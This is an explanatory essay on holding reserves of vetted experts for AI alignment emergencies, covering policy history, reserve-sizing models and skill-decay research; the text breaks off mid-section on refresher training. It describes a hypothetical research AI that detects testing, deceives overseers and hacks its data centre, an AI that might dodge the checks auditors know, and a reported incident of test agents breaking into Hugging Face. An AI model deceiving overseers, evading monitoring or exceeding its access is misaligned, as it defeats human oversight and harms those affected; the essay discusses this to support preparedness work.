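# Keeping standby capacity ready for late-stage alignment emergencies

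## What standby capacity for alignment emergencies means

Standby capacity is a stock of people, contracts, tools or equipment that an institution pays to keep in reserve and uses only when needed. An alignment emergency is a situation in which an AI system appears to pursue aims its developers did not intend and a response is needed within days or weeks. Fire services and armies have long held reserves, but AI developers and governments have only begun to discuss holding one for alignment emergencies.

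Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe such an emergency in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. A company has built an AI system that speeds up its AI research about tenfold. Tests show that the system can tell when researchers are testing it, can find new vulnerabilities in the software that confines it, and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. It usually behaves like a helpful assistant, but occasionally it takes steps to deceive someone or hack its data centre, apparently without motive. The evaluators doubt they could tell if it were planning something worse. Wasil and colleagues, writing with the US federal government in mind, advise using the first 48 hours to halt further development of the system, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and call a meeting of AI and national security experts.

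Those experts would need something to discuss. Somebody has to find out whether the odd episodes are accidents or signs of a hidden aim, and that means a good deal of work of different kinds:

- Reading transcripts, the records of what the system wrote and did. There may be many thousands, and it takes someone who knows how such systems normally behave to notice what is out of place.
- Labelling data, for instance marking a few thousand episodes as deceptive or innocent so that engineers can train an automatic filter to scan the rest.
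- A model audit, which is a search for hidden aims or dangerous behaviour in a trained AI model. Auditors may question the model, put it in tempting situations or go through its training data.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, in order to explain its behaviour.
- Computer forensics: going through server logs to learn whether the system has copied itself or left programs running elsewhere.
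- Advising whoever must decide whether to shut the system down, restart it or warn a government, including on how weak the evidence is.

A large AI company probably does some of this in an ordinary week. The emergency changes the amount and the deadline.

### What the responders would be looking for

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intended it to have. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, define misalignment as a situation in which a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what humans intended. They distinguish this from "pure malfunction", in which a system fails without any such deviation in its goals. Their example of malfunction comes from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what the odd character string "SolidGoldMagicarp" referred to, a model explained the word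 "distribute", a glitch with no hidden aim behind it. In an emergency, responders may well not know at first which of the two they are dealing with.

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is deceptive, which is why interpretability is on the list. Redwood Research, an independent alignment organization, illustrated this with two imaginary systems that give identical answers on all their training data, one because it is deceiving its developers and the other "for the right reasons". Comparing those answers can't distinguish the systems, but examining their mechanisms might. One method is to propose which internal parts produce a behaviour, disable them, and see whether the behaviour goes away. But when Redwood's researchers removed the influence of the parts they held mainly responsible for a small model's ability to pick out the indirect object of a sentence, the ability hardly suffered,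 because other parts changed what they did to compensate. A newcomer with two weeks to deliver a verdict could easily misread a result like that.

An alignment emergency can start well before a loss of control, when people suspect a problem but can still switch the system off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The dangerous time for alignment emergencies is the late stage, when developers are building AI that could soon transform the world or escape human control. Some authors call this period "crunch time" or the "endgame".

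### Reserves, permanent staff and late hiring

An institution can do this work without a reserve, either by employing permanent staff or by hiring once the emergency has begun. Permanent staff practise daily and know the current systems, but the institution will tend to employ only enough of them for ordinary weeks. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), US government hiring typically takes months, but days matter in a crisis, and mobilizing experts for a short time is a fundamentally different task from filling permanent posts.

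Standby capacity lies between these options. The institution does the slow steps beforehand (checking people's skill and trustworthiness, signing contracts, arranging security clearances and access to computers) so that only activation remains, which means deciding to use the reserve and following the procedure for calling it up. It might keep a vetted pool, which is a list of people or firms that have already passed such checks, or a contract that gives it first claim on a block of computing power. It pays for these things every year, whether or not an emergency occurs. A research team that has agreed to drop its projects and read transcripts for two weeks when called on is a borderline case, because it is partly permanent staff and partly a reserve, and its employer gets research out of it in the meantime.

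### How the idea developed

By 2021 some people in the alignment field were asking how to prepare for a final period, lasting perhaps a few months or a few years, in which researchers would do most of the useful alignment work. If so, much of the value of earlier work lies in equipping the researchers who will be working then. Some suggested that people learn the relevant subjects in advance, practice picking up new AI tools quickly, or spend a week or a month each year working as though cost did not matter. Others suggested fire drills, or a network of people who would ordinarily do other things but would switch to alignment on a signal. Such a network is a form of standby capacity, and it immediately raised the questions of who would give the signal, on what evidence, and how much of the scarce time would go into arguing about it. Nobody had worked out how its members would stay competent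 in the meantime.

Redwood Research tried out part of this. In the winter of 2022–23 it ran REMIX, a month-long programme in which a larger group than usual studied the internals of language models in parallel. Besides doing research and recruiting, Redwood wanted to practise running a "huge collaborative alignment project", because it thought it plausible that one would be useful at some point.

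Adding people does not automatically help with such a project. Redwood had expected a crowd working in parallel to produce rather unreliable results, because researchers had lacked a clear standard of evidence for explanations of a model's behaviour. Its remedy was "causal scrubbing", an algorithm that derives a large set of tests from a proposed explanation. The tests can reject an explanation but cannot confirm one, though Redwood still expected them to make reviewing everybody's work far more efficient. An institution that brings in fifty outsiders during an emergency would have the same difficulty checking their work, and would want a method ready before they arrive. A single month of practice also leaves unknown such things as how much the participants would remember two years later and how many would come back.

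Buck Shlegeris's plan for his own career at Redwood, *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023), separated preparing from acting more sharply. In the "midgame", interest in AI is mainstream but companies do not expect the systems they are building to be transformative, and alignment work is largely practice for later. In the "endgame", companies believe the models they are building will soon be transformative and could take over. Shlegeris thought researchers should not count on having time in the endgame to develop fundamentally new techniques, and should plan mostly to use methods that already look applicable. For planning, he assumed the midgame would last four more years, which was shorter than his median estimate, and the endgame three.

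Shlegeris pictures readiness as an expert who already knows the problem. He imagines the head of alignment at an AI company overjoyed to hire someone who has spent four years on a single question, such as how to choose the 0.1% of an AI's decisions that humans will review. The expert's skills fade little because they work on the problem all day. But somebody has to pay a full salary for years based on a guess about which problem will matter, and that guess could be wrong. Shlegeris was also quite uncertain about what should happen to organizations, including whether Redwood should dissolve in the endgame.

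Reports addressed to governments focused on institutions. Wasil and colleagues, who expected that officials might have only days or weeks to respond, proposed a federal preparedness office, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies, auditors embedded in AI companies, and written plans with activation triggers, flowcharts, and contact details. They also asked for regular drills and for revisions to the plans to address weaknesses the drills expose, which would help maintain this capacity. They did not say how often to hold the drills, or how hotline staff should keep their judgement sharp through years without calls.

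In the 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, a reserve could go unused during the event it was meant for. They recommended that AI developers set up escalation protocols and test them with regular training exercises. These exercises can show whether the right people are contacted, but checking whether those people can still audit a model requires a different test.

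Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research gave a reason to expect plans to go out of date. If some AI systems gain enough ability and access to cause a loss of control when something goes wrong, every later change in a system's capabilities, permissions or setting of use alters the risk. They write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Preparedness therefore has to be continuous, and their minimum requirements include "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans". They left a comprehensive treatment of how to maintain this state outside the scope of their work, and that treatment would probably have covered the upkeep of plans.

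In May 2026, Gruetzemacher surveyed these and later proposals and called the field nascent, with the most explicitly relevant work less than a year old. His own framework mainly covers containment, for instance by automatic circuit breakers, and making infrastructure resilient. It leaves out detection and verification, yet most of the labour in the scenario of the deceptive research assistant is verification, which means finding out what a suspect system is really doing. A team of auditors also needs practice to stay ready, whereas an automatic cut-off mainly needs inspection.

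Some governments have put AI emergencies into official documents. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave US officials 120 days to start work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The memorandum sets no size or training requirement for the reserve. In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the reserve also has no appropriations and no basis in statute that would let it survive a change of administration. The group wants Congress to charter a standing pool of experts who already hold clearances.

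### Decay, mistargeting and false readiness

Decay is the loss of usefulness while capacity lies idle. A spare tyre slowly goes flat, and people forget what they learned, change jobs and let clearances lapse. In AI the task also changes, so an auditor who remembers everything about the models of 2024 may still be of limited use on a system with a different design two years later.

Mistargeting means holding capacity that works but does not fit the emergency that comes. For example, a working water extinguisher is the wrong tool for a burning pan of oil. The US reserve could be mistargeted. The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including malfunctions and attacks. Officials who recruited to that definition would get people who are good at handling outages and security breaches, but not necessarily anyone who can search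 a model for a hidden aim.

False readiness is a gap between the readiness an organization reports and what it can do, as when an inspector signs the tag on a fire extinguisher every year without looking at the pressure gauge. An organization can check a pool of experts by measuring its ready fraction, the share of enrolled people (or stored items) that it can use when it calls. Suppose an agency lists 200 experts. Three quarters of them answer within two days, two thirds of those can leave their jobs, and three fifths of those can work with current tools. That leaves 60 people, a ready fraction of 30%. An agency that knows this can enrol more people or pay for training. If it believes it has 200, it may let a company continue a risky project because it is relying on experts who mostly can't help, and in that case it might have been better off with no reserve at all.

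Most organizations discover faults like these by using what they own. A reserve for alignment emergencies is rarely used, and a year without an emergency doesn't show whether it would work. Real incidents have started to provide some feedback. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But emergencies differ, so a good response to one is only limited evidence of how well the next will be handled. Stix and colleagues list as an open research question which minor incidents are warning shots for severe ones, and how far anyone can extrapolate from them. The technology also changes between emergencies, so by the time an institution has absorbed the lessons of one, some of them may no longer apply to the systems it faces.

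Evidence from armies, medical stockpiles and disaster services can show how fast unused skills fade, what share of a reserve turns up when called, and how much reported readiness differs from actual performance. These depend largely on people and institutions, so the evidence is relevant to alignment emergencies. Which skills such an emergency will require, and how quickly new AI systems will make a given skill or tool obsolete, can't be learned from these cases.

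## Theory: how much to hold, of what kind, and when

An institution that doesn't know what an alignment emergency will require has a good reason to wait before it prepares. The philosopher Toby Ord gives that reason, along with four reasons not to wait, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The essay is about several decades of work against existential risks, such as human extinction. It doesn't discuss reserves, but all five reasons are relevant to them.

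### When to prepare

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help against it. Someone could spend a decade making one kind of AI safe, then learn that another kind mattered more or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In a reserve, nearsightedness leads to preparing for the wrong problem, which is a reason to choose specialisms late. Until then, it is a reason to build up what Ord calls general purpose resources, such as money and influence, which people can apply to whatever turns out to matter. Security clearances and standard contracts are also general, because an auditor will need them whatever is wrong with the model.

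Course setting means finding out whether the current direction is right, and it is more useful the earlier it happens. An agency might have twenty people read last month's agent transcripts before it enrols five hundred. If the twenty spend most of their time waiting for access to the model, the agency has learned with little effort that it needs an access agreement more than it needs readers.

Self-improvement is also most valuable early, but Ord limits the term to lasting gains that "require only a small upkeep". Much of the training a reserve would need doesn't meet that condition. A method for checking strangers' work probably stays useful for years, but fluency with this year's auditing tools probably doesn't. Only experiments can show how fast that fluency fades.

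Growth is work done now that produces more labour later. Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building could well yield a hundred hours of labour eventually. A reserve grows this way if its first members train the next ones, which is a reason to pick some of them for their ability to teach. Ord also warned that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. In a vetted pool, rapid growth would also strain the vetting process.

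Serial depth is the number of steps that people must finish one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor before the ninth, however many builders there are. Ord was least certain of this consideration because the examples in the business literature lasted a couple of years at most, which is short compared with a plan for several decades. Serial depth matters much more in a two-week emergency, which is why a reserve arranges clearances and access beforehand.

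Together, the five considerations suggest doing slow and general work early and specialized work late. How late depends on how much time there is. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, includes a scenario in which AI research is fully automatic by the end of 2027. Waiting gains little over so short a period. Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than money in that scenario, because there would be hardly any time to train newcomers.

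Uncertainty about the date is itself a reason to start some direct work early, as Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued in reply to Ord. Many people will have a chance to work on a problem that arrives late, but only those working now can help with one that arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it, so that an extra unit of work is worth less the more work others will do. The value of work on AI that comes soon (within twenty years), relative to work on AI that comes in the five decades after, is then the product of three ratios:

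- how likely the soon case is compared with the later one (median estimate 0.22);
- how relevant today's work is to each (1.5 in favour of soon);
- how much more work the later problem will receive in total (10 times).

The product is 3.3, in favour of the less likely case. In a second model, where work now attracts more work later, the result reversed, with work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. The estimates came from five to eight colleagues and varied widely. Those for the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the form of the argument is more trustworthy than the figure of 3.3. Applied to a reserve, the argument favours having a few people ready now even if most of the danger lies years away, because almost nobody else would be prepared for an emergency next year.

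### Betts's three questions

"Ready" means little without a deadline and a task. In *Military Readiness*, a study of how the US armed forces prepare in peacetime, Betts (1995) asked three questions: ready for when, ready for what, and ready with what?

*'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'* (Galvin, 2023) explains two kinds of readiness for students of defence management. A unit with operational readiness has its people, equipment and training in place and can go now. A unit with structural readiness is incomplete, but its army can fill, train and move it before it is needed. Betts asked whether a force that is fully efficient in two days is more ready than a larger one that needs two months. The two kinds compete for money, and permanent alert also wears people out, which Betts calls "alert fatigue". An alignment reserve probably needs some of each. It needs a handful of people who can start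 immediately for the first 48 hours, and it may need hundreds more to read the transcripts, who could join in the second week. If they need three weeks to get access and learn the tools, they are structurally ready for a two-month emergency but too late for a two-week one.

Armies can keep the same units at high readiness or rotate the duty among units. Galvin reports the complaint that under a fixed system the low-priority units become dysfunctional and take far more effort to restore. Rotation would suit auditors because each would practice regularly and nobody would be on call all year.

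The question "for what" concerns mistargeting. Daniel Sukman, a US Army strategist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness*, added a point Betts had left out, that adversaries watch what a country prepares for and choose something else. An AI system with hidden aims could conceivably do the same if it had learned which checks its auditors know how to make, so the emergency that occurs may not be a random draw from the possible ones.

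"With what" covers which capabilities must be ready, and what they depend on. Sukman uses an example from Betts of a brigade at the highest level of readiness that can't leave within 90 days because it lacks ships and aircraft, and calls it a waste of money. Keeping an excellent auditor on standby is similarly wasteful if the developer's lawyers won't allow access to the model. The three answers also depend on one another, as Sukman notes, because a shorter deadline makes each ready unit more expensive, leaving money for fewer units.

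### How many people to enrol

Betts's questions do not produce a figure for how much to hold. A standard tool for calculating one is the newsvendor model, named after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy, loses sales if they run out, and can do nothing with leftover copies. In an early version from 1888, the economist Francis Edgeworth used the same reasoning to work out how much cash a bank should keep in reserve against withdrawals.

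For a pool of experts, the quantities are:

- q, the number of people enrolled;
- r, the ready fraction, so that rq people can work when called;
- D, the number of ready people an emergency turns out to need, which is uncertain;
- h, the yearly cost of keeping one person enrolled;
- p, the chance of an emergency in a given year;
- v, the loss for each person who is needed and missing.

Suppose the institution already has q people and is considering one more. The extra person costs h for certain. They prevent a loss of v only if an emergency happens (probability p), they turn out to be ready (probability r), and the people already enrolled are too few (probability P(D > rq)). The expected benefit is therefore p·r·v·P(D > rq). Each further person makes a shortage less likely, so the benefit falls as the pool grows, and the institution should stop when it has fallen to h:

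P(D > rq) = h / (p·r·v)

Minimizing the total expected cost per year gives the same answer. That cost is hq + p·v·E[max(D − rq, 0)], the fees plus the expected loss from missing people. Its derivative with respect to q is h − p·r·v·P(D > rq), which is zero at the point above, and the second derivative is never negative, so the point is a minimum. If h is larger than p·r·v, even the first person costs more than the loss they are expected to prevent, so the best pool is empty.

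*Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) gives the textbook formula, which leads to the same rule. The seller should stock enough that the chance of covering demand equals cu/(cu + co), where cu is the cost of being one short and co is the cost of having one too many. Here co is h and cu is v − h, so if everybody is ready, the chance of a shortage in a given year should be h/v. A shortage requires an emergency, so that chance is also p·P(D > q), and dividing both expressions by p gives the rule.

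As an invented example, suppose h is $20,000, p is 0.1, v is $1 million, and D is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1,000. If everyone enrolled is ready, the right-hand side of the rule is 20,000/100,000, or 0.2. The chance that D exceeds 800 is 0.2, so the institution should enrol 800 people. If only 40% are ready, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the institution needs 500 ready people and must enrol 1,250 to get them. Now suppose that spending another $10,000 per person on practice and keeping access up to date raises the ready fraction to 0.8. The right-hand side is then 30,000/80,000, or 0.375, so the institution needs 625 ready people and must enrol about 781.

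| | Enrolled | Ready | Fees per year | Expected loss from missing people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 0 | $0 | $50.0m | $50.0m |
| All ready, $20,000 each | 800 | 800 | $16.0m | $2.0m | $18.0m |
| 40% ready, $20,000 each | 1,250 | 500 | $25.0m | $12.5m | $37.5m |
| 80% ready, $30,000 each | 781 | 625 | $23.4m | $7.0m | $30.5m |

The reserve with the more expensive members is cheaper, and it supplies 125 more people. This is because the rule depends on h and r only through h/r, the cost per ready person, which is $50,000 in the third row and $37,500 in the fourth. Spending on upkeep is worthwhile whenever it lowers h/r. In the example, the institution spent $10,000 more on each member to reach a ready fraction of 0.8, and doing so would have been worthwhile for any extra amount below $20,000.

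By the same arithmetic, an institution that believes everyone is ready when only 40% are will enrol 800 people and get 320 who are ready. Its total expected cost is about $39.1 million, only $1.6 million more than if it had known the true share and enrolled 1,250. But it thinks its expected loss from missing people is $2 million a year when the real figure is $23 million, and most of the damage comes from acting on that belief.

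The best reserve size depends heavily on the chance p and the loss v, which are both guesses. With 40% ready, it is best to hold no reserve if the yearly chance of an emergency is below 5%. If v is $10 million, the rule gives a reserve of 2,375 people, and there may not be that many who can do the work. An institution can measure r, though, which makes it a good place to start.

The rule also covers only a single year. If p is 2% now and the institution expects it to reach 10% in two years, the institution doesn't need a pool today. But if the pool takes two years to build, the institution should start now, because today's decision determines how much capacity it will have then.

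The value of r also varies. The closest well-studied case is hospital staffing. *Nursevendor Problem*, a study of an emergency department in a large urban hospital, found absence patterns consistent with nurses being averse to shifts on which they expect more work. Planners who ignored this would schedule too few nurses. The workload in an alignment emergency will be close to the heaviest that members could face, so the share who answer a practice call in a quiet month may overestimate the share who would respond in an emergency.

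Absences can also have a common cause. Ryu and Jiang (2019), in *Nurse Staffing under Absenteeism*, point out that heavy snow keeps many nurses at home on the same day, whereas most earlier models treated each absence as independent. If 1,250 reservists each independently turn up with probability 0.4, the number who come will almost always be between 450 and 550. If instead r is 0.2 in half of all emergencies and 0.6 in the other half, perhaps because the members' own employers sometimes need them for the same crisis, then either 250 or 750 come, and the expected loss from missing people rises from $12.5 million to $15.6 million. Enrolling more people is a poor remedy, since the extra ones stay away at the same time as the others. In this example the best enrolment falls to 1,000. Recruiting from several kinds of employer would be better.

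More cautious versions of the model don't need an exact distribution. Ryu and Jiang choose the staffing that performs best under the worst distribution consistent with known averages and limits, and *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) does something similar for stock when a supplier may deliver only part of an order. Both need a few reliable figures about supply and demand, and nobody has even an average for alignment emergencies.

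### Generalists and specialists

So far everyone in the pool has been interchangeable. Suppose instead that an emergency will bring one of k equally likely kinds of need. A specialist can work on only one kind, and does one unit of work a day if that kind arises. A generalist can work on any of the k, but does only a fraction g of what the right specialist would do. The specialist's expected contribution is 1/k units a day and the generalist's is g, so the next person enrolled should be a generalist if g > 1/k.

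If there are four possible needs, such as transcripts, interpretability, computer forensics and data labelling, guaranteeing the output of 100 specialists whichever one arises would take 400 specialists, or 200 generalists working at half a specialist's speed. Even generalists working at 30% of a specialist's speed would be the better choice. The minimum speed at which generalists are better falls further as the institution becomes less sure what is coming. This comparison rests on assumptions that could easily fail in an alignment emergency.

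One assumption behind the rule g > 1/k is that only one need arises. If all four arise at once and each is short of people, every specialist is fully occupied and produces 1, while a generalist produces g. *Flexibility in an asymmetric system with prolonged service time at non-dedicated servers* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) shows how the answer changes with the load. In its model, two servers each have their own type of customer, and each can serve the other's customers at a fraction of normal speed. A customer who finds no server free is lost. When both types arrive equally often, helping each other raises the number of customers served only if that fraction exceeds ρ/(ρ + 1), where ρ is the average number of customers of one type who arrive during one normal service. At a ρ of 0.25, a helper's speed must exceed a fifth of normal. At a ρ of 4, it must exceed four fifths, because a server who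 is slowly serving someone else's customer turns away their own. The rule also fails when one need is already fully staffed. Once enough people are reading transcripts, another reader adds nothing, so the missing interpretability specialist is worth more than the rule suggests.

The rule also assumes that slow work adds up. That is true of reading transcripts, where two half-speed readers get through as many as one good reader, but not of interpreting a network's internals. Two people who only half understand those internals could both misread a result like Redwood Research's, in which other parts of a model compensated for the ones removed. Below some level of skill, g is effectively zero, or negative if a confident wrong verdict leads to a restart.

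Work that must happen in sequence is a further exception. If a specialist needs ten days for a chain of experiments, each depending on the last, a generalist working at half speed needs twenty, and adding a second generalist doesn't shorten that. If the deadline is in two weeks, the generalist contributes nothing. Generalists therefore suit the parts of the response that can be split among many people, such as reading transcripts, labelling, and making a first pass through logs, but a few specialists have to be on hand for the sequential parts.

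People with two skills are a possible compromise. *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, a 1995 paper about factories, found that plants that can each make only a few products get most of the benefit of plants that can make everything, if the overlaps form a chain. One plant makes products A and B, the next makes B and C, and so on until the last links back to A, so spare capacity anywhere can relieve a shortage elsewhere. Büke, Araz and Fowler (2013), in *Cross-Training with Imperfect Training Schemes*, report that under certain assumptions about demand such a chain reaches 98% of the output of full flexibility. An alignment reserve should not count on that figure, because demand may all fall on one need. If there are four needs, only half the people in a two-skill chain can then work on the one that matters, and they have no other work for the rest to take over.

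Training people after the need is known would avoid the guess. Büke and colleagues modelled a manager who can cross-train workers before demand appears, afterwards, or both. If late training works as well as early training, more uncertainty makes it better to wait. If it produces less capable workers, uncertainty beyond a certain level makes it better to train more people early, because the manager may otherwise be unable to meet a large demand at any price. In a two-week emergency, late training seems likely to produce less capable workers for interpretability and forensics. It could work as well as early training for labelling, where a day's instruction may be enough.

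### Arguments against a reserve

A permanent team, unlike a reserve, learns from its work every day. The stocking rule allows a rough cost comparison. If 40% of reservists are ready, each ready one costs $50,000 a year. If a permanent auditor costs $400,000 a year and is always available, the auditor is the cheaper source of emergency capacity when their ordinary work is worth more than $350,000 a year to the employer. That is plausible for a large AI company's tenth auditor but much less so for its five-hundredth. An institution should probably hire as many permanent staff as it has everyday work for, and have them supervise a reserve that provides the rest of its emergency capacity.

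Permanent teams would practise auditing in their everyday work, but they would also have to practise emergency coordination deliberately. Routine audits don't teach a company, a regulator and fifty outsiders to work together at a day's notice. Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that earlier systems for managing danger, such as those for nuclear accidents and epidemics, developed coordination through experience. Learning that way becomes undesirable or infeasible as possible harms grow and response times shrink.

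A more serious objection is that a reserve can make developers more reckless. A developer who knows that 500 experts are on call may release a model it would otherwise have held back. In the example, the reserve with 40% ready lowers total expected cost from $50 million to $37.5 million. If its existence raises the yearly chance of an emergency from 10% to 20%, the whole gain disappears. This calculation still favors the reserve too much, because it counts only losses that more people could have prevented. Suppose each emergency also does $1 billion of harm that no number of responders can avert. Then a rise from 10% to about 11% would make the reserve worse than having none.

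Mengesha, who favours more capacity to respond, accepts that prevention still comes first for existential risks, and warns that organizations may treat filed plans as sufficient preparation. One reply is that whether a reserve makes developers less careful depends on its terms. A regulator could forbid developers to count the reserve as a safeguard when they decide whether to release a model, and could charge the full cost of any activation to the developer whose system caused it. Another reply is that developers can be reckless without a reserve, as people were with fire before there were fire brigades. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a small change in behaviour is enough to cancel the reserve's benefit, and the case for a reserve depends heavily on rules like the two described above.

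Some emergencies will be over before anyone can activate a reserve. Forethought expects that a faster takeoff, meaning a quicker rise in AI capabilities once AI does the research, would leave human decision-makers and institutions less time to react. Only automatic cut-offs and the people already on shift can help against a system that does its damage in an hour. The reserve may still have work afterwards, because someone must find out what the system did and whether it is safe to restart. But emergencies that are too fast still weaken the case for enrolling people. If a reserve can help in only a share s of emergencies, p in the stocking rule becomes s·p. With 40% ready and a 10% yearly chance of an emergency, it is best to enrol no one once half of all emergencies are too fast.

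AI systems may eventually do much of the work. Forethought notes that once an AI can do a job, an institution can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. Money and computing power, both general-purpose resources in Ord's sense, would then replace much of the human pool. An institution could rely on the AI workers only if they did not share the fault they were investigating.

### Why reserves are likely to be too small

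A reserve worth having may still not get built, because whoever pays for it receives only part of the benefit. Mengesha argues that the ability to absorb failures is a public good, which benefits everyone while the costs fall on those who must "slow development, narrow deployment scope, or invest in standby capacity". Companies gain from speed and market share, and also from staying vague, since a published commitment to act at a given threshold limits their options later.

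In the running example, a reserve of 1,250 people costs $25 million a year and prevents $37.5 million of expected losses. A company that would bear only 40% of those losses saves $15 million from the reserve, so it does better to hold none. If 40% of the people enrolled are ready, a company that bears less than half the loss should enrol nobody, even when the reserve is worthwhile for society. Several companies could share the bill, but each would prefer the others to pay.

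Upkeep adds to the problem. Mengesha writes that the indicators meant to trigger a response need continuous money and attention, and that without both they become periodic check-ins that give no warning. Funders then see little return and cut funding further. A reserve of people could decline in the same way. A smaller practice budget would lower the ready fraction, the next exercise would go badly, and the poor result would become an argument for closing the programme.

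Mengesha's argument is theoretical, drawing on the economics of public goods, and does not measure what companies spend. Funding may also be thin because those in charge think an emergency is unlikely, and the stocking rule would justify thin funding if the yearly chance were below 5%. Either explanation could account for the lack of appropriations for the US government's new reserve of AI experts. The remedy depends on the reason, because a company that doubts the danger needs evidence, while one that accepts it but won't pay for everybody else needs a levy or a rule that also binds its competitors.

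Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and agencies file in advance what they would do in a set of scenarios and what resources they would use. Good plans could earn access to public computing power or government contracts, and organizations that failed to act when their own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Mengesha concedes that organizations might file detailed responses they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. A registry that promised contracts for good plans would reward such filings, unless someone also called the listed people from time to time and counted how many could start work.

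## Experiments on how fast unused skills fade

A reservist who can be reached and has the right clearance may still have forgotten how to do the work. Psychologists have studied this kind of forgetting for more than a century, first in simple motor skills such as typing, then in military tasks and medical procedures. Their results show roughly how fast a skill fades when the task stays the same.

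### Loss over periods of non-use

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which researchers had tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. It measured loss in standard deviations, which reflect how much people differ from one another. Someone in the middle of the group who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduces the results by length of time without practice and repeats the analysis using only skills that involve movement, again from studies published by 1998.

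| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: results | Average loss | Tatel, accuracy in motor skills: results | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 | 91 | 0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 | 14 | 0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 | 67 | 0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 | 6 | 1.12 |
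| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 | 7 | 2.51 |

Arthur and colleagues report a smaller loss after one to three months than after a week. Researchers used different tasks at different intervals, so the figures don't show how a single skill fades. Half the results came from gaps of a week or less. Only three came from gaps of more than a year, and Tatel gives their average as 1.27 in one place and 1.40 in another. Both analyses show a loss of more than one standard deviation after six months, which is a short time for a reserve to go unused.

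A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results on motor skills from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after 13 months. If auditing follows the same pattern, an auditor who is out of practice might read transcripts at nearly their old pace but miss more of what matters.

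These averages are a poor guide to any particular task. In Tatel's version of the analysis, the length of the gap accounted for only 14% of the differences between studies in how much accuracy people lost. Retraining everyone twice a year would be too frequent for some tasks and not frequent enough for others.

Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), which is a concern for auditing because it is mostly cognitive work. They also compared closed tasks, which have a fixed sequence and a clear end, such as taking a rifle apart, with open tasks, which need constant adjustment, such as keeping a sight on a moving target. Contrary to earlier reviews, open tasks showed the larger loss (1.04 against 0.71). They suspected this was because most of their open tasks were also cognitive. Wang's later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge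 and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found that cognitive demands make decay worse, but it found more decay on closed tasks. In Tatel's data, accuracy faded at about the same rate for both. Running a fixed set of tests on a model is a closed task and questioning it freely is an open one, but the results are so mixed that I don't expect the distinction to help anyone decide which to refresh first.

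People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Early studies found this consistently, though each had only one or a few subjects. In one that Tatel describes, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. A reservist who gets three days' warning may therefore do considerably better than they would in a surprise test.

### Refresher training

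Resuscitation is a useful comparison because many nurses and doctors seldom perform it but have to do it well as soon as it is needed. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

In 2019 Anderson and colleagues ran a randomized trial of how often nurses should practise. *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students' Transfer of Performance* reports that nurses who trained on a manikin every month performed better than those who trained every three, six or twelve months. But the monthly group also had more sessions over the year, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from spacing and how much from extra practice. In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) held the number of sessions fixed, randomly assigning 475 nursing students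 at ten US schools to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or a quarter apart. This design has a different drawback for planning a reserve, because the daily group finishes within a week and its last session can't show how well the skill lasts a year.

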